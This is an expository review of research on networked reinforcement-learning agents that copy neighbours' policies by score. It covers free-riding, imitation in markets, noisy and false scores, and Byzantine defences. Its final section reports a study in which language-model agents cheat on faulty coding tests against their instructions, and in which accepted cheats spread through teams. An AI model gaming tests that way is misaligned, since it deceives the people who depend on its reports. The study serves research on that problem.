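Target selection is the gathering task on a larger grid. Target selection and cluster are coordination games, and the other four are anti-coordination games. Broadcast ranges ran from 0.2 to 1.0 of the grid's diagonal, and the agents had one round for each kind of message. In every cycle, Benjamin and Abate measured the population-average return over 20 steps.

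Networked agents beat independent agents in all six tasks at every communication range, and independent agents hardly improved. In the four anti-coordination games, networked agents at every range also beat the central-agent population, which did about as badly as the independent agents and worse in shape formation. The central-agent population's results varied more between runs in target selection, disperse and beach bar. Benjamin and Abate attribute this to the central agent passing on its latest update whether it is good or bad.

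The exceptions are the two coordination games, in which networked agents with ranges of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 did worse than the central-agent population. Benjamin suggests that these populations probably failed to reach consensus, which matters most in tasks that reward alignment. The distances between corners in target selection also fit this explanation. Neighbouring corners are 19 cells apart and a range of 0.6 covers about 16, so populations with these three ranges could split into groups that could not compare policies, which cannot happen in a central-agent population.

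### Why a shorter range can be better

In the anti-coordination games, the order tended to reverse, with short-range agents doing better than long-range ones. The effect was clearest in target coverage. The thesis describes it more cautiously than the paper and adds that the differences may not be significant.

Assumption 8, that a gain in base quality outweighs a loss of diversity, explains this. The assumption holds while agents are learning to stand still, because even a suitable cell that holds the entire population gives a reward of 0, whereas moving gives −1.

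Later, most agents have learned to stay still in suitable places, and there is little base quality left to gain. Suppose that in target coverage 140 agents stand at each of three corners and 80 at the fourth. The agents at the least crowded corner receive 1.83 per step and the others 1.27, so the policies from that corner score highest. If those policies send an agent to that corner from anywhere, and every agent adopts one, all 500 end up there and receive 0. An even split would have given them 1.39 each. Agents with communication ranges of 0.6 or less can't copy policies from another corner once they have settled, which keeps the agents spread across the corners. The same limit on communication hurts them in target selection.

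In Beach bar, moving closer to the central point can lower an agent's reward even where it still improves base quality. Moving one cell closer adds 1 to the reward, but the agent loses more than that if the new cell holds over 2.7 times as many agents as the old one.

The reversed order does not contradict the theorem that one round beats none, because the independent agents never learned to stay still and had plenty of base quality left to gain. But it does mean the theorem cannot be used to choose the best amount of communication. That amount also depends on the purpose of training, since agents eventually need consensus if the goal is one policy for a much larger population, but can keep different policies if only these 500 agents matter.

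### More rounds, broken links and greedier copying

Benjamin and Abate repeated the six tasks with ten communication rounds instead of one. In the coordination games, agents with short ranges now earned almost as much as agents with long ranges, although their results varied more between runs. In target selection, networked agents of every range now outperformed the central-agent population. In target coverage, agents with ranges of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 earned slightly less than with one round, as did agents with the shortest range in shape formation. This would be expected if extra rounds make the agents more alike.

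Raising the number of rounds to fifty made little further difference. Cluster was the only task in which some networked agents still did not beat the central-agent population. A cycle with fifty rounds also takes 90 steps in the environment instead of 41. The experiment raised the number of rounds for all three kinds of message together, so it can't separate the effect of more copying from that of better estimates of the average reward and the mean field.

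Networked agents also did nearly as well when each link had a 90% chance of failing. Several populations even seemed to do better in shape formation, perhaps because they stayed more diverse, but agents with the shortest range did worse there. When the central learner's link to its population failed at the same rate, that population learned more slowly even in the cluster task, where it had previously kept up.

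Losing 90% of links is a less severe test than it sounds because these networks are very dense. At the longest range every agent has 499 neighbours, and it still has about 50 with 90% of links down. Even at the shortest range, an agent in the middle of an evenly filled grid has about 110 neighbours and keeps about 11. A sparse fleet that lost the same share of its links would be in a much worse position.

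Benjamin and Abate also held the temperature near zero for the whole run, so that agents always adopted the policy with the highest score they received. Networked agents still beat both alternatives in every task except cluster, but their returns were generally lower and less steady than with a rising temperature, probably because small differences between scores late in a run are often due to chance. Always choosing the highest score also pushes the population towards a single policy, which reduces diversity in the anti-coordination games.

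### What it means to beat the central agent

Benjamin and Abate also changed what the agents could see, one item at a time, to find out why networked agents did better than independent ones. Giving every agent the true mean field or the true average reward did not help the independent agents. Hiding the mean field from every agent made little difference to the networked ones, since the best behaviour in these tasks does not require observing it. Benjamin and Abate conclude that exchanging policies was the main cause of the networked agents' advantage.

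The experiments made selection unusually valuable because each agent had only 20 steps per cycle to learn from, on a grid of 400 cells, which is enough for a crude update at best. Benjamin and Abate tried 20, 50 and 100 steps and kept the lowest value to show that communication helps even with settings that others might call undesirable. That choice also put the central-agent and independent populations in conditions that suit them badly. The curves don't show how much of the gap would remain if every learner had 100 or 1,000 steps.

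The central agent is under the same limit. Over 150 cycles it trains on 3,000 steps, while the other 499 agents move around but no agent learns from their experience. A networked population trains on 1.5 million steps in the same number of cycles, so the comparison is between one learner and 500 learners that together have 500 times as much experience.

A trainer linked to every agent could do much more than send out a policy. Because the agents are interchangeable, it could train one network on all 10,000 steps that the population collects in a cycle, which would make its estimates far less noisy. The question would then be whether choosing among 500 poor updates beats making one good one. Benjamin and Abate discuss a 2023 method by Cui and colleagues that trains centrally and then lets agents act on their own, but they do not test against it.

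A central computer could also select a policy by collecting all 500 scores and sending out the policy with the highest one. A networked population with the longest range and a temperature near zero does the same in a single round, because every agent receives every score. A central system could therefore also have the advantage of many updates. With the network, however, the population can choose a policy without a central system and can continue to do so when some of its members fail.

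The six tasks also leave one question about common goals untouched. In the four anti-coordination games, if all agents are still, the average reward is

Σ μ(s) (c(s) − ln μ(s))

where c(s) is the closeness bonus in beach bar and 0 in the other three. This average is highest when c(s) − ln μ(s) is the same on every cell that the agents may occupy. But c(s) − ln μ(s) is exactly the reward of one agent on cell s, so the same condition leaves no agent with a better cell to go to. The distribution that is best for the group is therefore also the one that self-interested agents would settle into, leaving aside the cost of moving. In the two coordination games, private and common rewards both favour gathering in one place.

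Agents that copy by private score are thus unlikely to harm the group in these tasks by pursuing their own interest. When all agents trained only on their own rewards, the networked populations lost little, while the central-agent population lost more, particularly in target selection.

### Larger grids and self-interested agents

In their 2026 paper on games, Benjamin and Abate tested agents that each maximise their own return, again using neural networks, on grids of 50 by 50 and 100 by 100 cells. The central agent again learned only from its own samples.

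In the gathering task, networked agents improved on both grids, while the central-agent and independent populations hardly did. In the cluster task on the larger grid, the central-agent population improved more slowly than networked agents with any range and ended lower. On the smaller grid, it beat the networked agents with the shortest range. The central-agent population seemed to do worse as the grid grew from 2,500 cells to 10,000, but the networked populations did not. Benjamin and Abate suggest that the quality of updates varies more with neural networks than with tables, so selecting the better updates helps more.

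The paper also has two tasks in which the best action depends on something that moves:

- In one, agents push an object to the edge of the grid. The object tends to move away from the side with the most agents, so they have to agree on a side.
- In the other, a simulated shark heads for the most crowded cell, and agents do better if they stay together and far from the shark. The shark also takes a random step 1% of the time.

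Networked agents earned more than independent agents in both tasks. They appeared to beat the central-agent population at pushing the object but only matched it at avoiding the shark, so selection does not always beat a single learner, even one with so little experience. Estimates of the crowd's distribution from one round of messages were nearly as useful as the true distribution, though agents with short ranges did slightly worse with the estimates when pushing the object.

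### From simulated agents to robots

None of these experiments used physical robots, and Benjamin does not claim to offer a real-world case study. The idea closely resembles *distributed embodied evolution*, a swarm robotics method in which robots pass controllers to their neighbours while they work. Benjamin and Abate note the resemblance but compare their agents only with the central-agent and independent versions of their own algorithm.

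In the simulations, any number of agents can occupy one cell, and crowding never slows them down. Five hundred real robots could not all gather at one point, and trying to do so would affect how each one moves. Benjamin and Abate leave more realistic environments, and tasks in which crowding affects movement, to future work.

Timing is another difficulty, because all the agents collect experience, train, score their policies and exchange them in step. A robot that does not finish its update in time may have to act on its old policy, which is one problem covered by the experiment with failed updates. Benjamin and Abate acknowledge that the nested stages require synchronisation and want to simplify them.

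Sending the messages may be the hardest part. At four bytes per parameter, a network with 180,000 parameters takes up 0.72 megabytes. If 500 robots within range of one another each broadcast their network once per cycle, they would send 360 megabytes, which would occupy a shared 10-megabit-per-second radio channel for almost five minutes. Robots could avoid most of that traffic by first broadcasting only their scores and then requesting the one policy each has chosen. At a temperature near zero, robots that can all hear one another would choose the same policy, so only one robot would need to broadcast its network, which would take about half a second.

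## When copying a better-performing neighbour lowers the common return

In many cooperative problems, an agent can earn a high score at its neighbours' expense. Agents can also score well by luck or broadcast false scores. In each case, a population that copies the agents reporting the highest scores can end up with a lower common return. Copying by private score was unlikely to harm the group in Benjamin and Abate's six tasks, because what was good for one agent was usually good for the rest.

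### A free-rider among five agents

Economists use the *public goods game* to study contributions to a common project. Suppose five agents each decide whether to pay 1 into a pot. The pot then triples, and all five share it equally whether or not they paid. If everybody pays, the pot is worth 15 and each agent receives 3, a net gain of 2. If one agent keeps its money, the pot is worth 12 and everybody receives 2.4. The free-rider gains 2.4, while the other four each gain 1.4.

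| Agents that pay | Net gain of a payer | Net gain of a free-rider | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | – | 2 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

A free-rider always gains 1 more than a payer in the same group. If all five agents can hear one another and always adopt the policy with the highest score, a single free-rider turns them all into free-riders in one communication round. Their net gain is then 0, compared with 2 when everybody paid.

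Raising the adoption temperature barely helps. If the agents play the game at each of the 20 scoring steps, the free-rider scores 21.1 and each cooperator scores 12.3. Even at a temperature of 1, the highest that Benjamin and Abate use, each cooperator switches to the free-rider's policy with a probability above 99.9%.

Their theorems do not cover this game, which is neither a coordination game nor an anti-coordination game. A payer's net gain rises from −0.4 to 2 as the number of payers grows from one to five, but a free-rider's falls from 2.4 to 0 as the number of free-riders grows over the same range.

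The theorems' conclusions also fail, even if the scores are perfectly accurate. Suppose the five agents pay with probabilities of 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Each expects 2.4 from the pot, so their net gains are 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8. The policies and returns all differ, the scores rank the policies correctly, and the agents can reach consensus. But they agree on the policy that pays least often, which gives them an average of 1.2. They would have averaged 1.6 without communication or with a central agent chosen at random.

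In Benjamin and Abate's method, agents train on the average reward but choose which policies to copy by private return. Here, paying costs an agent 1 and brings it back 0.6, so it lowers the agent's own reward by 0.4. It also adds 2 to the group's total, which raises the average by 0.4. The training updates should therefore favour paying, but the copying favours free-riding.

The credit-assignment problem pushes agents further towards free-riding as the population grows. If 500 agents share one pot that still triples, a payment raises the average reward by only 0.004, but a free-rider still scores 1 more per step than a payer.

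### Firms that copy the most profitable rival

A similar problem can arise in markets. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996) analyses firms that choose how much to produce, tend to copy successful rivals and occasionally experiment. In the long run, they all choose the *Walrasian* output, at which the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

*Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2008) uses a market with three firms in which production costs nothing and the price is 120 minus total output.

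| Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 1,200 | The best the three can do together |
| 30 | 30 | 900 | The Nash equilibrium |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | The Walrasian outcome |

Suppose all three firms produce 20 and one raises its output to 21. The price falls to 59, so that firm earns 1,239 and its rivals earn 1,180 each. They copy it, and each of the three then earns 1,197. Further steps take them to the Nash equilibrium, where each produces 30, and beyond it. If one firm moves from 30 to 31, its profit falls from 900 to 899, but its rivals' profits fall to 870, so they still copy it. The process stops when each firm produces 40. A firm that then cuts its output to 39 earns 39, but its rivals earn 40 and have no reason to follow.

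Copying the leader rewards a firm for being ahead of its rivals, even if it got there by harming everyone, including itself. Part of this harm shrinks as the number of firms grows. With N firms, each produces 120/(N + 1) at the Nash equilibrium and 120/N at the Walrasian outcome. These outputs are nearly the same for 250 firms, because one firm hardly affects the price. But joint profit is highest when each firm produces 60/N, about half as much, so a large population still ends up far from the cooperative optimum.

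The theoretical result is fragile because it assumes that all firms have the same costs and that each sees every rival's output and profit. Apesteguia and colleagues give one firm a slightly lower fixed cost. That firm can still be the most profitable after a small change in its output, so the others copy it whether the change leads towards the Walrasian output or away from it. If firms can adjust their output in small enough steps, every output that all three could share keeps recurring in the long run. Robots make the same mistake when they copy a neighbour that scores well only because of where it stands.

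Apesteguia and colleagues had 45 students play the market game in groups of three for 60 rounds. The students did not know how profits were calculated, but they saw what the others in their group chose and earned. In simulations of firms that copy the leader and experiment 10% or 20% of the time, a cost advantage for one firm raised profits by more than 35%, but it made no significant difference among the students. Their most common output was 40 with and without the cost advantage, and their profits were about 40% below those at the Nash equilibrium. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that the students may have been trying to beat one another instead of copying, so the experiment supports the predicted outcome better than it supports copying as the cause.

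*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends Vega Redondo's result to a wider class of games, including games in which players draw on a common resource, such as a fishing ground, and contests in which they spend money to compete for a prize.

### When local copying sustains cooperation

In these games every agent affects every other, but cooperation has a better chance if agents both interact and copy locally. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) review a large body of work on this question in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*. The work began in biology but also applies to the spread of behaviour among people. In the standard model, a cooperator gives up c to give each of its neighbours a benefit b, and a defector does neither. According to *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, defectors drive out cooperators if everybody interacts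 with everybody else, but Nowak and May (1992) found that cooperation can emerge on a grid where players interact only with their four or eight nearest neighbours.

A ring of agents shows how this works. Suppose each agent has two neighbours, b is 3 and c is 1, and at every step each agent copies the highest earner among itself and its neighbours. If all agents cooperate, each earns 2 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 4. Now one agent defects:

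1. The defector earns 6. Its two neighbours each receive one benefit and pay two costs, so they earn 1. They copy the defector, and there are now three defectors in a row.
2. The defector in the middle now earns 0, because it has no cooperating neighbour, and the two on either side of it earn 3. The nearest cooperator on each side earns 1, but its other neighbour, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators, earns 4. It copies that neighbour and continues to cooperate.

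Defection stops spreading at three agents, but it would have reached everybody if all the agents had interacted with one another. Cooperators survive on the ring because most of their benefits go to other cooperators, whose high earnings are visible at the edge of the group. Restricting who can copy whom is not enough by itself to protect cooperation. If 500 robots share one pool, a free-rider still scores higher than any contributor, however short the communication range is.

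Random choices make cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose a group of cooperators on the ring borders a group of defectors, one agent at a time reconsiders, and the adoption temperature is very high. An agent then adopts each of its three options with a probability close to ⅓, plus a small amount proportional to how far that option's score exceeds the average of the three:

- The last cooperator chooses from scores of b − 2c (its own), 2b − 2c and b. The score for defecting exceeds the average by (4c − b)/3.
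- The first defector chooses from scores of b (its own), 0 and b − 2c. The score for cooperating exceeds the average by (b − 4c)/3.

The cooperating group tends to grow if b is more than 4c and shrink if b is less than 4c. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation survives when agents always copy their best-performing neighbour but tends to shrink when they choose almost at random.

Ohtsuki and colleagues obtained a general rule of this kind in 2006 for large populations in which scores have only a small effect on who copies whom. If each agent has k neighbours and always copies one of them, evolution favours cooperation when b/c is greater than k. If an agent can also keep its own strategy, as in policy adoption, b/c must be greater than k + 2, which is 4 on the ring, where k = 2. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain in dense networks. An agent in the middle of Benjamin and Abate's grid has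 about 110 neighbours even at the shortest range, so the benefit would have to be more than about 112 times the cost.

*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extends these results to links of different strengths, provided the strengths add up to the same total for every agent. It replaces k with an "effective degree", a measure of the number of neighbours that takes link strength into account. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) covers games with more than two players, including public goods games. For a large class of these games, its approximations suggest that a network promotes cooperation more than unrestricted mixing does.

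### Spreading a better convention

Copying can also help or hinder a population that has settled on the worse of two conventions. Suppose two agents earn 4 each if both follow convention A and 3 each if both follow convention B. If they differ, the one following A earns 0 and the one following B earns 2. Both do best when they follow A, but B is safer because it earns an average of 2.5, compared with 2 for A, against a partner equally likely to follow either.

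The agents are again on a ring, with three adjacent agents following A and all the others following B. The middle of the three earns 8 and the outer two earn 4 each. The nearest B-followers earn 5, and those further away earn 6. If agents see only their immediate neighbours, the nearest B-follower compares 4, 5 and 6 and stays with B, because the agent earning 6 follows B. If they can see two places in each direction, it also sees the agent earning 8 and switches to A. A, the better convention, then spreads by one agent on each side at every step until the whole ring follows it.

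Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2008), in *Contagion and efficiency*, prove that on arbitrary networks only the efficient action can spread from a small group to the whole population, provided that interactions are not too global and information travels far enough beyond the agents who interact. In *Imitation, local interactions, and efficiency* (2006), they had found that copying on a ring can select the efficient convention if agents interact with more than their immediate neighbours but not with everybody.

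The condition about global interactions excludes the variant of the gathering task in which the north-west corner gives three times as much reward as the others. In this variant, a robot's reward depends on the fraction of the whole population at its corner, so a small group at the north-west corner receives very little. If all the other robots are at the north-east corner, the north-west group must contain more than a quarter of the population before its members receive more than the others.

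Limited information does more damage when a group's result depends on the lowest effort among its members. *Imitation and the Role of Information in Overcoming Coordination Failures* (Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, 2010) studies agents that each choose a level of effort. An agent's payoff is the lowest effort among itself and the agents it interacts with, minus the cost of its own effort. Suppose five agents all interact, effort ranges from 1 to 7, and each unit costs 0.5. If all five choose 7, each earns 3.5. If one drops to 1 by mistake, it earns 0.5 and the other four earn −2.5, so they copy its lower effort.

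If agents receive information only from those they interact with, the lowest effort is the only long-run outcome on any network. If they sometimes also hear about success elsewhere, high effort prevails when there are more separate neighbourhoods than agents in the smallest one. For example, if 250 robots work in 50 separate teams of five, five simultaneous experiments are enough to create one successful team that others can copy, while undoing high effort everywhere would take a mistake in all 50 teams at once.

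### Luck in the highest score

Even if no agent gains at the others' expense, the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Suppose an agent receives several policies, each with a true value of 5, and their scores contain normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Policies compared | Expected excess of the highest score, in standard deviations | Expected highest score |
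|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.3 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 6.5 |

Copying the apparent winner does no direct harm here, because that agent's policy is as good as the others. But the agents gain nothing, and in an anti-coordination game their policies also become less diverse.

Copying becomes harmful if some policies have noisier scores than others. Suppose half of 500 policies always score 5, and the other half score 7 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 4. The highest score is practically certain to be a 7, so agents that always copy the top scorer adopt a policy worth 4. Adopting the policy of a randomly chosen central agent would have given them 4.5 on average. This breaks Benjamin and Abate's second assumption, that scores rank policies in the order of their true returns, and the errors systematically favour worse policies. Distributed Q-learning has the same weakness.

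Agents can test a policy more reliably by averaging several separate scores than by extending a single discounted score, in which later rewards count for less and less. If each step's reward has an independent random error, the error in a 20-step score with γ = 0.9, relative to the total weight of the rewards, is about 26% of the error in one step. Extending the test for ever would reduce this only to 23%. Averaging four independent 20-step tests halves the error, but adds 60 steps to a cycle that otherwise takes 41. The benefit is smaller if successive tests are similar, as they are for a robot that stays in the same corner.

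Raising the adoption temperature takes less computation, but it does not help agents distinguish good policies from lucky ones. Suppose the true values of 500 policies have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the scores add errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the agents adopt the highest-scoring policy, its score is about 0.96 above average, but its true value is only about 0.10 above average. At a temperature of 1, the adopted policy's score is about 0.10 above average and its true value about 0.01. Luck accounts for 90% of the apparent advantage in both cases, and the higher temperature also loses most of the real gain.

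A higher temperature limits the damage from policies with unusually noisy scores. In the example with steady and erratic policies, the expected value of the adopted policy rises from 4.0 at a temperature near zero to 4.2 at a temperature of 1 and 4.5 at 10. A higher temperature also keeps several policies in the population, so one lucky but poor policy is less likely to displace all the others before the next test. However, it weakens selection, as in Benjamin's test with a fixed temperature of 100.

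### False scores and faulty neighbours

If an agent's reward sensor is broken or the agent lies, its neighbours could reject impossible scores. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, for example, no 20-step score with γ = 0.9 can exceed 8.8. But a false score of 8.8 would pass this check and can still do great damage. Suppose one agent falsely reports 8.8, the other 499 score 5, all 500 can hear one another, and the temperature is 1. About 8% of agents adopt the false agent's policy in the first round. The score travels with the policy, so the second round starts with about 40 copies of the false claim and the share rises to about 80%. After the third round it is above 99%. Extra communication rounds can therefore spread bad policies as well as good ones.

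A similar problem arises when agents average their estimates but one of them broadcasts its own and doesn't average in the others'. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta prove in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* that, for fixed policies, all the agents' estimates converge to those this agent would learn alone. When the policies change too, all the agents end up optimising that agent's objective, up to the error in its estimates.

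An agent that ignores its neighbours' estimates can lead the whole group to choose a worse plan. In the earlier example, three agents in a line receive rewards of 0, 3 and 9 under the first joint plan and 3 each under the second. If agent 1 never updates its estimate of 0 for the first plan, agents 2 and 3 keep averaging towards 0. After 30 exchanges, both value the plan at less than 0.14, although it is the better one for the group. All three then prefer the second plan, which is better only for agent 1. This can happen without any intent to harm, for example when a robot's receiver has failed but its transmitter still works.

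Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta also simulated five agents on a six-by-six grid. Each agent had its own target cell and lost reward for its distance from the target and for collisions. After 200 episodes of training, all five reached their targets when there was no adversary, but when one agent was an adversary, only that agent reached its target. The others had learned to increase the adversary's return, which hardly depends on whether they reach their own targets.

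Agents can defend against bad agents by discarding the H largest and H smallest values they receive for each parameter and averaging the rest, where H is the largest number of bad agents the method is meant to withstand. This *trimmed mean* stops a single absurd value from distorting the average, but it also discards values from honest agents with unusual experience. If three agents with rewards of 0, 3 and 9 discard the highest and the lowest, they are left with 3 instead of the true average of 4, and the better plan no longer looks better than the other.

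Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, point out another weakness. An attacker can keep every parameter within the accepted range and still distort the estimate as a whole, for example by raising the weights of selected features. In their method, an agent uses each neighbour's parameters to estimate the error in that neighbour's latest prediction, which is a single number. It then trims and averages these numbers and uses the result in its own update. An attacker that sends thousands of parameters can therefore influence only one number at a time.

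The cooperative agents' estimates provably stay bounded and reach agreement if each cooperative agent has at most H *Byzantine* neighbours and the network is (2H + 1)-robust. Byzantine agents may act however they like and send anything, including different messages to different neighbours. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. Five agents all linked to one another form a 3-robust network and can tolerate one Byzantine agent. A large ring is only 1-robust and can tolerate none.

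If the Byzantine agents' policies converge, the cooperative agents' policies converge to the neighbourhood of a local maximum of their own average return. That maximum depends on how the Byzantine agents behave, so it may be well below what the group could achieve without them. Removing the Byzantine agents' influence completely would be much harder. Figura, Lin and colleagues cite a result for agents that try to agree on the average of a list of numbers, in which the number of reliable agents must grow in proportion to the number of Byzantine agents times the length of the list. For a neural network with 180,000 parameters, that would require an enormous population.

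These defences do not carry over easily to policy adoption. Limiting the values agents accept limits the harm when they average those values, but when they adopt a policy because of its score, a plausible score can accompany any policy. An agent could discard the highest few scores and lose little in a large population, since among 500 honest scores the second highest is only about 0.3 standard deviations below the highest. But a dishonest agent could then claim a slightly lower score. Testing a policy before keeping it could give better protection, but would take more steps in the environment.

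Benjamin does not calculate how many agents would have to broadcast false information, or how much, to change the policy that a population reaches, but notes that real applications may require this calculation. Benjamin suggests building on *power regularisation*, which limits how much one agent's messages can affect another, and also points out that an unreliable channel could corrupt messages even if every agent is honest.

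### Copying conduct among language-model agents

A score can also be wrong because the test behind it is faulty. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies this in teams of language-model agents. The agents copy each other's behaviour but do not exchange trained policies. Each model's parameters stay fixed, and an agent changes its behaviour only because of what it has seen other agents do.

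Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six models. The agents worked on programming problems that each contained a faulty test, so no correct answer could pass every test. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agents to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that could see their teammates' work, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

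When Vaid changed only the label on an identical cheat, agents copied it much more often if the record marked it as accepted. The label was only part of the cause, because 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had judged their teammate's cheat, and the reviewer had rejected nearly all of those cheats. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat signals permission, and that any visible cheat also shows agents a method that works. The models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

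The behaviour also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheat and left all work unlabelled. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share at 12%. In smaller teams, a warning was much less effective once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, and 82% of agents then cheated despite the warning.

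The copied behaviour did not always last. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. By contrast, an agent that adopts a neighbour's trained policy keeps following it until another update or copy replaces it.
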